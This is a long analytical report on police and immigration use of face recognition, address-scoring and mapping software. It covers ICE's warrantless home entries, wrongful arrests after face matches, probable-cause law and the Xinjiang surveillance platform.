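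The omission is serious when the address is machine-generated, because an immigration judge's order settles whether the government may deport a person but not where he lives, and the order may be years old. If ELITE gives a high score to an out-of-date address, nobody outside ICE has to look at the record before officers break in. It is not publicly known whether this has happened.

The department's general counsel, Jimmy Percival, defended the policy in the Wall Street Journal. His main argument, quoted in CBS News' *Legal scholars raise concerns about internal ICE policy authorizing entry into homes*, is that a person with a final order has "already seen a judge, presented his case, received due process". He also argued that people in the country illegally have weaker protection than citizens under the Fourth Amendment, the US Constitution's ban on unreasonable searches and seizures. He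 cited court decisions that accept administrative arrests of deportable people.

Many people with final removal orders have not presented a case to anyone. Immigration judges issued hundreds of thousands of removal orders in 2025 against people who had failed to appear in court, according to government data cited in *New ICE policy allows officers to enter homes without a judge's warrant* (Williams, 2026). These judges work for the Justice Department, and the attorney general can dismiss them.

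There is little precedent for forced entry. Lyons relied on *United States v. Lucas* (2007) in his Senate testimony, according to a transcript from Capitol Releases, but the fugitive in that case was an escaped prisoner. A 2021 decision by a Texas judge is closer, since it concerned an immigration arrest and endorsed entry on an administrative warrant. But the officers in that case had not entered the man's home, as the law and policy journal Just Security points out. It says there is little case law because the department had long conceded the point, so courts rarely had to decide it.

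Orin Kerr, a leading Fourth Amendment scholar, thinks the policy is probably unlawful, though he does not consider the government's position frivolous. The Supreme Court has long held that a warrant requires a neutral magistrate, and an ICE supervisor is not neutral about an ICE arrest. Six former general counsels of the department have also rejected Percival's argument.

The department has not released its full reasoning. Lyons's memo cites a determination by the general counsel's office, but the journalist Gill (2026) reports in *DHS Refuses to Release Email Justifying Warrantless Entry by ICE* that her lawsuit for the records produced only a redacted email from an ICE lawyer.

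### The Minnesota ruling and the lawsuits since

On 11 January 2026 ICE officers went to the Minneapolis home of Garrison Gibson, a Liberian man with an old deportation order. He asked for a warrant before he would open the door. According to his sworn declaration, the officers left, came back with a larger group and smashed the door open with a battering ram while his wife and children were inside. They showed his wife an administrative warrant only after they had handcuffed him.

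Six days later, federal judge Jeffrey Bryan ordered ICE to release him. Davis Vanguard's *Judge Rules ICE’s Warrantless Home Entries Unconstitutional* quotes Bryan's finding that the arrest violated the Fourth Amendment because officers had entered by force without consent or a judicial warrant. Bryan also found that ICE had broken its own regulations by giving Gibson no reason for ending his supervised release.

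The ruling clearly rejects the practice, but it decided only one man's detention, and other judges do not have to follow it. Gibson wore a GPS ankle monitor and had reported to ICE on 29 December, so the agency had good reason to know where he lived, and bad data was not the issue in the case. ICE also did not need to break down his door to arrest him. After the ruling, it detained him again at a routine check-in, then released him later the same day.

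Three community groups in Boston are challenging the memo. In Lawyers for Civil Rights' *Memorandum of Law in Support of Plaintiffs’ Motion for Partial Summary Judgment* (2026), they argue that no neutral magistrate issues a Form I-205, and that the form will not always give officers a reasonable belief that the person lives at the address and is at home. The second argument could matter a great deal for address scores, because if a court accepts it, ICE would have to show why it trusted an address, even for a person it may lawfully deport.

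The court may never reach these arguments. The department says that the policy has not harmed the groups themselves, according to Law360's *DHS Says Warrantless Entry Challengers Lack Injury*. The groups reply that they have had to spend more time advising immigrants about their rights. In June, Judge Julia Kobick refused to give the government three more months to respond, according to the docket for *Greater Boston Latino Network v. Noem* in Pollard (2026). When she heard the case late in the year, she was troubled by the idea of officers entering homes on an administrative warrant but doubted that the groups could sue, La Opinión reports.

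Gibson and five other people filed a second lawsuit in Washington in April (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, *Gibson Brown v. Mullin*, 2026). He can claim a more direct injury than the Boston groups can, because ICE broke down his door. But to get the policy struck down, he may have to show that it could affect him again.

In spring 2026 ICE told its officers to stop entering homes without a judge's warrant. *Immigration Agents Told to Use Judicial Warrants for Home Entry* (Franganillo Diaz, 2026) reports that ICE gave the instruction verbally and that two department officials had received no formal written guidance. The legal review behind the suspension was still unfinished when Kobick heard the Boston case. ICE could therefore resume the entries without publicity, as it had begun them.

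Judges have imposed some outside checks on other ICE operations. In the Brooklyn case of the 13-minute warrant, ICE filed nothing with an immigration court until more than five hours after the arrest. According to Manríquez, Judge Ramón Reyes ruled in October 2026 that ICE can arrest and detain people under the law behind most such arrests only after it makes that filing. The ruling would create a dated record outside ICE before an arrest, but it does not require anyone to review that record.

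A California judge examined the data itself that month. ICE agents had planned to visit homes in nine states to question people about their voter status. The judge blocked some of the visits after finding that the government had relied on flawed data that targeted US citizens (Briseño, 2026, *Judge Halts DHS Voter Probes Over Flawed Citizenship Data*).

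## Whether a face match is enough for an arrest warrant

American police departments commonly tell officers that a face match is only a lead, but a department's policy does not bind a judge. Whether a match can justify an arrest by itself depends on what the Fourth Amendment means by probable cause. The argument that it can has three premises:

1. A judge may issue an arrest warrant if there is a fair probability that the person committed the crime, which is much less than proof.
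2. Face search software is reliable.
3. The software matched this person to the crime.

The first premise is settled law. The second is true when the photograph is good and the search is well run, but a judge can seldom tell whether they are. The third is flawed because the person in the picture may not be the offender.

### What counts as a fair probability

The leading case is *Illinois v. Gates* (1983). In 1978 police in Bloomingdale, Illinois, received an anonymous letter accusing Lance and Sue Gates of dealing drugs. The writer predicted that Sue would drive their car to Florida and that Lance would fly down a few days later to drive it back full of drugs. Police watched the couple and saw much of this happen. The Supreme Court upheld the search that followed, though it agreed that the letter alone would not have been enough. It dropped a rigid two-part test for informants and told judges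 to weigh the totality of the circumstances, including how truthful a source is and how the source knows.

Like the letter, a face match is an accusation from a source that nobody can question. The letter contained predictions that only someone close to the couple was likely to get right. A match contains no predictions, but a detective can work some out. If Weller robbed the pharmacy, he was not at work that evening and his phone was probably near the shop. Confirming either would add a lot to the match, because neither is likely to be true of an innocent man who lives miles away, whereas confirming that he owns a cap would add almost nothing.

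The Supreme Court has never set a numerical threshold for probable cause, and guilt does not have to be more likely than innocence. In *Maryland v. Pringle* (2003), the Court let police arrest all three men in a car containing cocaine, though the drugs might have belonged to only one of them.

By that standard, many matches would be enough for a warrant. In the invented example of 1,000 searches, six out of seven leads pointed to the right person. But if six strangers in the gallery would score as high as Weller did, the probability that he is the robber, based on his score alone, is at most one in seven. Both calculations could apply to searches at the same analysis centre. To know which was closer to the truth, a judge would need the gallery's size, the image's quality and the other candidates' scores, and she rarely gets any of them.

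*Plausible Cause*, an article in the Vanderbilt Law Review, argues that even a high probability is not enough for a warrant, because police must be able to explain why the facts suggest wrongdoing and a judge must be able to scrutinise that explanation. For a face match, the explanation is that the suspect looks like the person on camera. A judge could test that to some extent if officers attached the camera image and the suspect's photograph to the application.

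### Reliable under what conditions

Supporters of face search can point to the law on drug dogs. In *Florida v. Harris* (2013), the Supreme Court held unanimously that a dog's alert can supply probable cause if the dog has done well in controlled tests, even without records of its mistakes in the field. Face search algorithms also go through very large controlled tests, and the best do extremely well.

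The comparison between a face match and a police dog's alert is weaker than it looks. A certification test usually covers the dog and its handler together, doing roughly what they will do at the roadside. NIST's face recognition tests cover only the algorithm, not the officer who photographs a screen with his phone, the analyst who chooses among twenty faces or the sergeant who reports the result as a percentage. A search that returns a fixed number of candidates will also always produce a face, while a dog does not always alert.

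The ACLU argues in its Ohio brief that face recognition is "inherently unreliable", which is hard to reconcile with how well the best algorithms do on good photographs. It is easier to defend the more modest claim that nobody can tell from a name alone how reliable the search that produced it was. Clearview seems to accept something like this. According to the brief, the company warns on its website that real-world conditions can reduce accuracy and that its system is not meant to be the only means of identifying someone.

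### The person in the picture

Even a correct match establishes only whose face is in the picture. An impostor sent an undercover officer photographs of a Jacksonville man, whom the Florida Trib identifies by his first name, Nick. More accurate software would not have helped Nick, because the photographs were of him. Deputies handcuffed him at the supermarket where he was an assistant manager, and he spent a night in jail. A court then ordered him to live apart from his two young children, and the case cost his family $45,000 in legal fees and lost wages.

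A murder case in Cleveland, Ohio, has a similar gap. The appeals court's opinion, *State v. Tolbert* (Calabrese, 2025), describes the investigation. On 14 February 2024, street cameras recorded a man in a dark Adidas tracksuit shooting another man in the back, then heading towards 403 East 152nd Street. Six days later, detectives watching a live feed saw a man with a similar build, hairstyle, clothing and walk leave that area and go to a shop. They sent stills from the shop's cameras to the regional fusion centre, an office where police agencies share intelligence. The centre searched with Clearview's facial recognition software, and the result pointed to Qeyeon Tolbert, who was on parole.

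The face that the software compared was therefore that of a man in a shop. The detectives themselves had decided, from his build, clothes and walk, that he was the gunman. They may well have been right, but the face match could not confirm that he was the gunman.

### What the officer has to tell the judge

The Cleveland detective swore that police had "received an identification" from the fusion centre. He did not mention face recognition or the report's disclaimer, which told investigators to treat the result as a lead and verify it independently. According to the ACLU's brief, which cites the hearing transcript, the search had returned photographs of several people.

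To challenge an affidavit like this under *Franks v. Delaware* (1978), a defendant must show that the officer made a false statement knowingly or with reckless disregard for the truth. The court then deletes the statement and considers whether the rest still amounts to probable cause. If it does not, the warrant is void and prosecutors cannot use what the police found. Courts apply a similar test to omissions, considering whether the officer left out a fact recklessly or to mislead the judge, and whether including it would have defeated probable cause.

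Recklessness is difficult to prove. In Ohio it means that the officer had serious doubts that their statement was true, and an officer who fully trusts a face match has no such doubts. Automation bias can therefore protect a warrant from challenge, unless the defendant shows that the officer had good reason to doubt the match.

In April 2026 a federal appeals court held that statements in an affidavit must be truthful but need not be correct, according to Law360's *SWAT Search Of Innocent Family's Home Legal, 8th Circ. Says*. The court ruled against a Missouri family whose door a tactical team had broken down after Apple's Find My app placed a pair of AirPods from a carjacked vehicle at their address. Police eventually found the AirPods in the street outside.

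Ohio has another rule that fits face matches better. Under *State v. Castagnola* (2015), an officer may not present a significant inference as a fact and keep the basis for it from the judge. An inference's significance depends on how directly it bears on probable cause and how complicated the reasoning behind it is. The claim that a fusion centre identified Tolbert seems significant on both counts, because it supplied the suspect's name and rested on an algorithm's ranking of faces.

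The trial judge suppressed the evidence from Tolbert's flat in January 2025, including a 9 mm pistol and a black Adidas tracksuit. The judge compared the fusion centre to an anonymous informant and said that a warning about its reliability would have raised "a red flag". In September 2025 the appeals court reversed the decision because the judge had made no findings about false statements, omissions or hidden inferences. It sent the case back without deciding whether a face match can support a warrant. The prosecution has since brought a second appeal, and in April 2026 the ACLU filed a brief defending the suppression. The appeal still appears to be undecided.

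Prosecutors argue that the match was only one part of a larger investigation, according to Biometric Update's *Ohio case could redefine legal standards for police use of facial recognition*. Their argument is reasonable. A search warrant concerns a place, so police did not need Tolbert's name to search the flat. They had footage of the gunman running towards the building, and had later seen a man who looked like him use its front door. But nobody claimed to have seen the gunman enter that building on the night of the murder, and the defence argued that the video showed him going in and out of a different building. Because there was other evidence, the courts could resolve Tolbert's case without deciding whether a match is enough.

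### The Kentucky ruling

Alain Vizcay Osorio's lawsuit tests that question more directly, since he alleges that the police had no evidence except a face match. *Que el algoritmo no te mande en cana*, a report on the Argentine legal news site Diario Judicial, describes the case in detail. In August 2024 a man with a fake Texas driving licence tried to cash a cheque at a bank in Florence, Kentucky. The teller refused, and the bank's cameras recorded the man's face clearly.

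Detective Ryan Kilmer ran a still through face search software, which linked it to a police mugshot and to a Facebook profile under another name. For reasons not in the record, he concluded that the profile belonged to Osorio, the man in the mugshot. Both men were Black and had facial hair, but their heads, haircuts, features and complexions differed in the images filed with the court. Kilmer swore that he had found the mugshot with investigative tools and that the men matched.

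Police arrested Osorio in Florida in January 2025 and sent him to Kentucky, where he got out on bail 15 days after his arrest. Prosecutors dropped the charges in May because he could show that he had been at work in Nebraska, where he lived, when the man presented the cheque.

On 6 November 2026 Judge S. Chad Meredith refused to end the lawsuit. A warrant that looks valid normally defeats a claim of unlawful arrest, so he first had to apply the test from *Franks*. He found that, without the investigative tools and the matching photographs, the affidavit described a crime but gave no reason to think that Osorio had committed it. Florence police policy also stated that a match cannot establish probable cause without further investigation, so Kilmer had notice that he could not rely on the match alone, even if he sincerely trusted the machine.

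Kilmer cited an earlier decision holding that officers do not make an unlawful arrest merely by failing to verify information. Meredith replied that nobody in that case had accused the officer of misleading a judge, and that the unchecked information had come from an FBI file. He thought relying on the FBI without checking was very different from relying on AI without checking.

The detective also claimed qualified immunity, which protects officials from damages unless they broke clearly established law. He pointed out that no court had yet ruled it unconstitutional to rely on face recognition alone. Meredith answered that earlier decisions already barred arrests based on unreliable evidence or recklessly false statements, and that the case was obvious even without them. He imagined a detective who walks down a street consulting a Magic 8 Ball, a fortune-telling toy, about each passer-by,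 then gets a warrant for the person it picks out by swearing that he used investigative tools.

Meredith conceded that face recognition is probably more reliable than the toy but thought that trusting either without question was much the same mistake. The analogy is a good argument against concealment but a weaker one about evidence, because a match carries real information and the toy's answer carries none.

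The decision leaves most of the case open. Kilmer had asked for judgment on the pleadings, a ruling on the written claims alone before either side gathers evidence. At that stage a judge must assume that the plaintiff's allegations are true. Meredith has not found that Kilmer misled anyone, and ID Tech reports that he denies wrongdoing. If the evidence shows that Kilmer checked more than Osorio alleges, he could still receive immunity. Other judges do not have to follow the ruling. It concerns a match with no corroboration, so it does not settle what happens when a witness also picks the same man from a line-up.

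### Robert Dillon

A witness did pick out Robert Dillon, a commercial crabber from Fort Myers, Florida. The account below is based on allegations in the ACLU's *First Amended Complaint* (2026).

Late on 2 November 2023 a man in a McDonald's in Jacksonville Beach repeatedly asked a girl under 12 to leave with him. The next day an officer used his phone to photograph the security footage on a computer screen. The restaurant's manager told the lead investigator, Scott O'Connell, that the man was a regular customer. On 15 December a sergeant from the Jacksonville Sheriff's Office reported that face recognition had found "a 93% match on facial features" to Dillon, who lived more than 300 miles away.

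O'Connell phoned Dillon that afternoon. Dillon said he had never been to Jacksonville Beach, apart from passing the exit on the highway, and that he had a scar running from his hairline to his nose. O'Connell replied that he was convinced it was Dillon. Dillon then called the police in both cities, and both told him the call sounded like a hoax or a scam.

In January O'Connell had an analyst search licence plate readers for Dillon's two vehicles. The readers had not recorded either vehicle anywhere in the county on the day of the incident, or the day before or after. An officer showed the manager six photographs, and she wrote that she was "100% percent sure" about Dillon's. The file then has no entries for six months. O'Connell applied for a warrant on 31 July 2024, and a judge signed it the next day.

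The affidavit presented the match and the line-up as though they supported each other. It left out Dillon's denial, the plate search, the fact that he lived 300 miles away and the manager's statement that the suspect was a regular. The denial and the plate search matter less, because guilty people also deny things and plate readers miss cars. But a man who lives that far away can hardly be a regular at a local McDonald's, and the manager was the only witness to identify Dillon. O'Connell relied on her for the identification and withheld the part of her account that contradicted it.

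A deputy arrested Dillon at home on 26 August and told him the investigation was "all Jacksonville". Dillon spent a night in jail and pledged the title to his truck to get bail. Prosecutors dropped the charges on 24 October.

Jacksonville Beach police would say only that all warrant requests go to the state attorney's office, which decides whether to proceed. A sergeant in the Jacksonville sheriff's office had reported the 93% match, but the sheriff, T.K. Waters, said he would probably kick out of his office anyone who brought him a face recognition hit as probable cause. The sheriff's office in Pinellas County, which runs a face search database that many Florida forces share, said the officer had been wrong to base probable cause solely on such a result.

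O'Connell could answer that he relied on the manager's identification as well as the match. His department's policy required officers to make their own "identity determination" but did not explain what that involved. The complaint concedes that an officer could reasonably have read the policy as allowing a line-up to serve that purpose. That concession helps him, but it also suggests that the policy was inadequate.

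### Angela Lipps

In July 2025, US marshals arrested Angela Lipps, a Tennessee grandmother, at the request of police in Fargo, North Dakota. The police were looking for a woman who had used a false military identity card to withdraw tens of thousands of dollars from banks, and face recognition software had suggested Lipps. According to press reports, a Fargo detective compared the surveillance pictures with her driving licence and social media photographs, and wrote that her face, build and hair seemed to match. The software had already selected Lipps because she resembled the suspect, and the detective was checking for that same resemblance.

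Lipps said she had never been to North Dakota. She spent more than three months in a Tennessee jail awaiting transfer and then almost two more in Fargo, though some accounts put the total at nearly six months. Her lawyer obtained bank records showing that she was making everyday purchases in Tennessee, more than 1,200 miles away, at the time of the frauds. Police reportedly first interviewed her in December, and prosecutors dropped the case days later, on Christmas Eve.

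The match had come from police in neighbouring West Fargo, who were investigating a similar fraud. They reportedly did not seek charges against Lipps because they thought the evidence was too weak, but Fargo police acted on the same match. Fargo's police chief later acknowledged errors and said his detectives would stop relying on West Fargo's system. ID Tech reports that the city now faces a lawsuit over the arrest.

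Several simple checks could have exposed the mistake in either case.

| Check | Dillon | Lipps |
|---|---|---|
| Speak to the suspect | The detective phoned but allegedly kept no record of the denial | Police reportedly waited until she had spent five months in jail |
| Establish where the suspect was | Plate readers had not recorded his vehicles; police did not seek phone or bank records | Her bank records placed her in Tennessee |
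| Compare physical details | A scar from hairline to nose | Recent photographs, beside the bank's footage |
| Look for another suspect | Older footage of a regular customer; records of the mobile order he had apparently placed | Other candidates from the face search |
| Ask colleagues | The sergeant could have supplied the other candidates and their scores | West Fargo police could have explained why they did not seek charges |

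Some of these checks are harder than others. Police usually need a court order or a subpoena for a suspect's bank records, and a warrant for detailed phone location history. But an innocent suspect will often provide these records voluntarily, and Dillon had offered to cooperate. Police had time to check in both cases. O'Connell waited more than seven months between the match and the warrant application.

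Extradition partly explains the long detentions. A court in the state where police find the suspect checks that the papers are in order and that the prisoner is the person named in them, but it does not reconsider the evidence. Dillon, who was arrested in the state that accused him, was released the next day. Jalil Richardson, whom Jacksonville deputies had brought from North Carolina over a car theft, spent nearly three months in jail. A search of a national database can easily produce a suspect who lives 1,000 miles away, whom a detective working from local witnesses and informants would seldom accuse.

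### The line-up and the Detroit settlement

A line-up built from a match, like the one in Weller's case, can repeat the error. According to the ACLU, witnesses chose the wrong person from a set of photographs in more than half of the wrongful arrests it knows of. This safeguard has therefore failed repeatedly, but the proportion does not measure how often it fails, since a witness who rejects the lookalike usually prevents an arrest, and the case is never counted.

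Courts have still accepted such identifications. In February 2023, Detroit police arrested Porcha Woodruff over a carjacking after a face search of petrol station video led them to her and the victim picked her photograph. Insurance Journal (2025) reports that a federal judge ruled against her in August 2025. The judge noted that the officer had not been immediately aware of evidence that would have cleared Woodruff. In the same opinion, which the ACLU quotes in its Ohio brief, the judge warned that face searches "may be fundamentally unreliable". Woodruff's lawyer planned to appeal.

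The ruling is less inconsistent than it sounds, because once officers have probable cause, the Fourth Amendment does not require them to investigate every innocent explanation before making an arrest. The case therefore depended on whether a match followed by a line-up amounts to probable cause. A court that counts the two as separate pieces of evidence will tend to find that it does. But if the witness merely repeated the software's mistake, the line-up added hardly any evidence.

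Detroit has since adopted a stricter rule than the one the judge applied to Woodruff's arrest. The city's police arrested Robert Williams in January 2020 over watches stolen from a shop and held him for about 30 hours. A security contractor had picked him from a set of photographs, although she had seen the culprit only in the shop's video. In a settlement in June 2024, the city paid Williams $300,000 and agreed to change its procedures.

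Detroit police may no longer arrest someone based only on a face match, or on a match followed by a line-up. They may not hold the line-up unless they have independent and reliable evidence linking the person to the crime. The city also agreed to train its officers and to audit cases since 2017 in which police used face recognition to obtain an arrest warrant. A federal court can enforce the agreement for four years.

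The most useful part of Detroit's rule is the order of the steps. Once a witness has chosen a face, the choice can replace her original memory, and finding better evidence later does not undo that. If Jacksonville Beach had followed the rule, the officer could not have shown the manager Dillon's photograph until somebody had found a sign that Dillon had been in the town. The rule's weakness is the word "reliable", because a detective convinced of a suspect's guilt may count a similar jacket as reliable evidence. Elsewhere, police face no such restriction unless a state or city adopts one, as Indiana has. A committee in New Jersey's legislature has advanced a bill to limit the use of face matches in arrest warrants.

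### How many wrongful arrests

In July 2026 the ACLU counted 15 known wrongful arrests in the United States that followed incorrect face matches, and other counts from the middle of the year reach 16. These counts are minimums. The ACLU's complaint does not name Osorio, although prosecutors had dropped the charges against him more than a year earlier. Nick's arrest might not count, since the match was correct.

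Cases can also take years to come to light. St. Louis police arrested Christopher Gatlin in August 2021, and the public learned of the case in January 2025. Kimberlee Williams's case took almost five years to emerge. She lived in Oklahoma and spent six months in jail over bank frauds in Maryland, a state she said she had never visited before police flew her there. A bank investigator had told the police in one county that face recognition pointed to her. The Washington Post's *‘That wasn’t me’* reports that the police did not mention this when they sought charges. By the time Williams found out, the three-year deadline for a lawsuit had passed.

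One of the other two county forces that charged Williams would not discuss her case but told the newspaper that it independently corroborates outside tips and that a judicial officer reviews all charges for probable cause. Rules that apply only to searches by the police would not cover her case, because a bank did the searching.

People who plead guilty to crimes they did not commit are probably missing from the count too. If cases continue to take years to become public, more wrongful arrests from 2025 and 2026 will probably emerge.

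The 15 known errors cannot give an error rate, because nobody publishes a national figure for arrests that followed a face search. The number of searches cannot replace that figure, because many searches lead nowhere and one investigation may involve several. Middleburg Heights, an Ohio suburb of 15,000 people, ran 1,377 searches in 2025, according to News 5 Cleveland's *Northeast Ohio police lean more on facial recognition technology*. Dividing the known errors by all the searches in the country would greatly understate the risk of error when police arrest someone after a match.

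### What the police gain

The strongest argument for the tool is that it quickly produces names when police would otherwise have none. The Middleburg Heights police chief, Robert Swanson, told News 5 Cleveland that identifications which used to take weeks or months, if they came at all, now take minutes. In one case officers searched for a man who had stolen headsets from a shop and compared the result with a driving licence photograph. They arrested him on a warrant two weeks later, after he had, they say, returned to the shop in the same clothes. His return would be good corroboration because it didn't depend on anyone picking his face from a list produced by software.

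In 2018 police in Annapolis, Maryland, caught a gunman at the offices of the Capital Gazette newspaper. He would not give his name, so they identified him with a face search, and he later pleaded guilty to murdering five people. Defence lawyers have used face searches too. In Florida, public defenders used Clearview to trace a passer-by who had pulled their client, Andrew Conlyn, out of a crashed car. Prosecutors had accused Conlyn of driving when his friend died in the crash, but they dropped the case after the witness confirmed that Conlyn had been in the passenger seat.

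Figures on the overall benefit are less informative. The New York Police Department reported 2,510 possible matches from 9,850 requests in 2019, including possible matches in 68 murders, but did not say how many were correct. The department said it knew of no false arrest in the city based on a face match, but in April 2025 its officers wrongly arrested Trevis Williams.

None of the successes above depended on treating a match as enough for an arrest. In Annapolis the police already had the gunman in custody, and in Florida the lawyers could ask the witness what he had seen. A correct match usually makes corroboration easier to find, because once police have the right name they can look for the clothes, the phone and the car.

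Requiring corroboration would prevent police from arresting some guilty people when a video is the only evidence. If the culprit is a stranger to the victim, left no fingerprints and has thrown away the clothes, police may have the right name and still be unable to arrest him. The same limit has applied to anonymous letters since before *Gates*, even when the writer was telling the truth.

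## Sweeps planned from lists and maps

Officers use a face search to look for the person who committed a crime, but they plan a sweep from a list of people or a map of an area. They arrive expecting to be able to arrest some of the people they find. The list may give them a good reason to visit a place but no reason to arrest any particular person.

### Suspecting a person and selecting a category

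Individual suspicion is based on facts that connect one person to one offence. In category selection, officials pick out people who share a trait, such as a neighbourhood, a type of job or an entry in a database, because they believe offenders are more common in that group.

American courts usually require individual suspicion. In *Ybarra v. Illinois* (1979), police with a warrant to search a tavern and its bartender for heroin also searched the customers. The Supreme Court held that being near a suspect was not enough to justify a search, even though one customer, Ventura Ybarra, was carrying heroin. In *Maryland v. Pringle*, the Court allowed the arrest of three men who were in a small car with cocaine, because it reasoned that they were probably acting together.

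The reason is partly historical, since the Fourth Amendment was a reaction against general warrants, which named no suspect and let British officials in the American colonies search more or less where they liked. There is also a practical reason. Weller could answer the accusation that he robbed a pharmacy, because he was at work, but he had no way to answer the claim that many offenders live in his building, which might be true but has nothing to do with him.

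Individual suspicion is hard to separate cleanly from suspicion of a category, since any description of a suspect is also a category. "A tall man in a red jacket who left the shop at nine" counts as individual suspicion because it concerns a known event and fits very few people. Immigration enforcement often has no such event, because the violation is the person's presence in the country. Officers therefore look for traits that tend to go with unlawful status, and large numbers of citizens share most of them.

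Judges disagree about how far officers may rely on such traits. In July 2025 Maame Frimpong, a federal judge in Los Angeles, barred immigration agents from stopping people solely because of their ethnicity, language, location or type of work, or any combination of these. The Supreme Court suspended her order that September. Justice Brett Kavanaugh, writing only for himself, said that ethnicity can be a "relevant factor" alongside others, according to the Immigration Policy Tracking Project. In dissent, Justice Sonia Sotomayor wrote that the government had in effect declared all Latinos in low-wage jobs "fair game".

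That dispute was about stops, and an arrest requires more. Immigration officers may arrest someone without a warrant only if they have probable cause to believe that the person is in the country unlawfully and is likely to escape before they can get a warrant. A database may help with the first question but can seldom help much with the second, which depends on things like whether the person has a settled home, a job and family nearby.

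### Who decides when a filter chooses

Before the arresting officer makes the formal decision in a sweep, somebody else has decided which records put a person on the map and which areas look promising. Those earlier choices may matter more than the officer's.

In an invented example, a map marks everyone with any past immigration record. An apartment complex has 60 pins, and 6 of those people are deportable. A nearby street has 10 pins, and 5 of those people are deportable. A team that goes where the pins are densest will choose the complex. It can arrest at most one more deportable person there than on the street, but it may stop 54 people with a right to be in the country instead of 5. If the person who set up the map had limited it to recent deportation orders, the team might have gone to the street.

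Nobody in this example has to act carelessly. The officer can question each person politely and fairly, but he only meets people in the place selected from the map. The analyst who chose the filter meets none of them, and a reviewer who reads one arrest report at a time will not see the filter.

A map could instead simply help officers plan their route, if every pin stood for a person with a current warrant and a recently checked address. Sending officers where they are likely to find the people they are looking for is also a sensible use of their time.

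### The Xinjiang platform

The most extreme documented case is the Integrated Joint Operations Platform, a police system in Xinjiang, a region of western China. Since late 2016 the Chinese government has subjected the region's 13 million Uyghurs and other Turkic Muslims to mass detention and political indoctrination, according to Human Rights Watch's *China’s Algorithms of Repression*. The platform combines data about residents from many sources and flags people it rates as potentially threatening. Officials then investigate these people and detain some in political education camps.

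Some of the best evidence comes from the China Cables, leaked Chinese government documents that the International Consortium of Investigative Journalists published in November 2019. One bulletin covers a single week in June 2017, when the platform flagged 24,412 "suspicious" people in southern Xinjiang. The authorities sent 15,683 of them to "education and training" and placed another 706 in criminal detention, so about two-thirds of those flagged lost their liberty within days.

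The platform was producing almost 3,500 names a day, which makes it hard to believe that the high detention rate reflected good flags and proper checks by officers. Another leaked bulletin, on users of a file-sharing app called Zapya, told officers to investigate tens of thousands of people one by one and send anyone they could not clear for "concentrated training". This was a review of a kind, but it put the burden of proof on the person flagged, because an officer who found nothing either way was supposed to detain them.

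Between January 2018 and February 2019, Human Rights Watch learned what could lead to a flag by reverse-engineering the mobile app that officials use to communicate with the platform. The app prompted officials to look into people who used an unusual amount of electricity, whose phones had gone offline, or who were driving a car registered to somebody else. It also had them record whether residents avoided their neighbours or used the back door, and whether their phones had any of 51 network tools, including WhatsApp and many virtual private networks. Most of this behaviour is legal, and much of it has an obvious innocent explanation. Officials could record such explanations in the app, so they had some room to correct the machine.

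Maya Wang, a China researcher at Human Rights Watch, told reporters that some residents had buried their phones in the desert to avoid the system (Taipei Times, 2019). Doing so could make things worse for them, because the system might later treat a missing phone as suspicious.

The app shows what officials looked for, and a leaked list from Aksu, a prefecture in Xinjiang, helps to show what happened to the people they found. The list, which Human Rights Watch analysed in December 2020, names more than 2,000 detainees whom the platform had flagged and gives reasons for holding them, including studying the Quran without permission, repeatedly switching off a phone and having too many children. For about one in ten, the reason was "terrorism" or "extremism", mostly without any mention of violence. The authorities detained one woman over "links to sensitive countries" because she had received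 four calls from a foreign number, which her sister answered when Human Rights Watch rang it.

The Aksu list contains only people who were detained, so it cannot show how many others officers investigated and let go. But it does show that a phone call could be enough reason to detain someone.

China's embassy in London called the China Cables fabricated and said the camps were vocational training centres that had prevented terrorism. The Taipei Times reports that the government has also said surveillance in Xinjiang is needed for security and the region's economy. The threat was real. In March 2014, attackers whom the government identified as Xinjiang separatists killed 31 people at a railway station in Kunming. But with so few attackers among 13 million people, a search based on phone habits and electricity bills would mostly find harmless people even if it worked as intended. The government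 has not explained why the woman's calls from her sister justified locking her up.

### What ELITE shows an officer

ELITE, the Palantir tool that ICE uses, shows possible deportation targets on a map. An officer can open a file on each person, which includes the 0-to-100 address score. The addresses come partly from the Department of Health and Human Services, according to 404 Media's *‘ELITE’*. The outlet says ICE uses the tool to find places where many people it might detain could be living. It later published a version of the user guide in *Here is the User Guide for ELITE*.

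Address data from a health department can help ICE find a person it has good reason to arrest. Collecting it for that purpose also means people who gave their address to get help may be easier to find than people who avoided the government altogether.

The fullest public account of how officers use the map comes from a lawsuit in Oregon, *M-J-M-A- v. Wamsley*. One officer testified that ELITE was "kind of like Google Maps" and marked people with an "immigration nexus". According to Biometric Update's *ICE surveillance app comes under scrutiny in Oregon court fight*, testimony showed that this term could mean little more than some earlier contact with immigration authorities. Even an immigrant who arrived lawfully and later became a US citizen could have such a nexus.

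Such a broad filter is likely to catch people who have followed the rules, because applying for a visa, a work permit or citizenship creates a record. Officers also testified that, "generally speaking", ELITE's leads were "not accurate". Nobody gave an error rate, and it is not clear whether the officers meant that the addresses were old, the people were not deportable, or both.

### The operation in Woodburn

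On 30 October 2025 an ICE team watched an apartment complex in Woodburn, a farming town in Oregon, after receiving "intelligence" from the agency's Portland office. In a group chat, one officer called the site "target rich", meaning that several vehicles there belonged to people with a criminal or immigration nexus. It is unclear how much of the intelligence came from ELITE.

The officers then read out licence plates, apparently at random, to a colleague who looked them up in a database. They saw a man get into a white van. Its registered owner was on a target list, so they followed it without confirming who was driving. A plate check can establish who owns a van, but farmworkers often travel to work in someone else's vehicle.

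The officers later said they had suspected smuggling or trafficking. The judge, Mustafa Kasubhai, rejected that explanation as unfounded and a pretext. In his view, the officers had picked Woodburn and similar towns because many agricultural workers lived there.

The lead plaintiff, a farmworker identified in court as M-J-M-A-, was among those arrested that day. An officer photographed her and ran the picture through Mobile Fortify, ICE's face recognition app. It returned a "similar person", but the officer "wasn't sure if it was her or not". A second search returned a different person. The two searches gave different results, so the officers should have realised that they did not know who she was. ICE nevertheless moved her to a detention centre in Tacoma, Washington, the same day.

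By mid-December, ICE had released five farmworkers it detained in Woodburn, according to OPB's *Five farmworkers released after Woodburn ICE detentions deemed unlawful* (2025). The last to be released was a 22-year-old woman from Guatemala who had been on her way to a holly farm. A judge had ordered her deportation in 2017, when she was 14. Federal judge Ann Aiken ruled that ICE could not hold her because the 90-day period for removing her had long expired. A database could therefore have correctly shown her deportation order even though officers had no lawful reason to keep her in custody.

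The team was also under pressure to make arrests. An ICE agent testified to verbal orders to aim for eight arrests a day. In June 2025 The Guardian reported that senior ICE officials had told officers by email to "turn the creative knob up to 11" to find ways to arrest more people. A daily target makes a dense cluster of pins on a map more attractive, because a team that spends the morning checking one address may make no arrests that day.

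### What the court ruled, and what it said about the software

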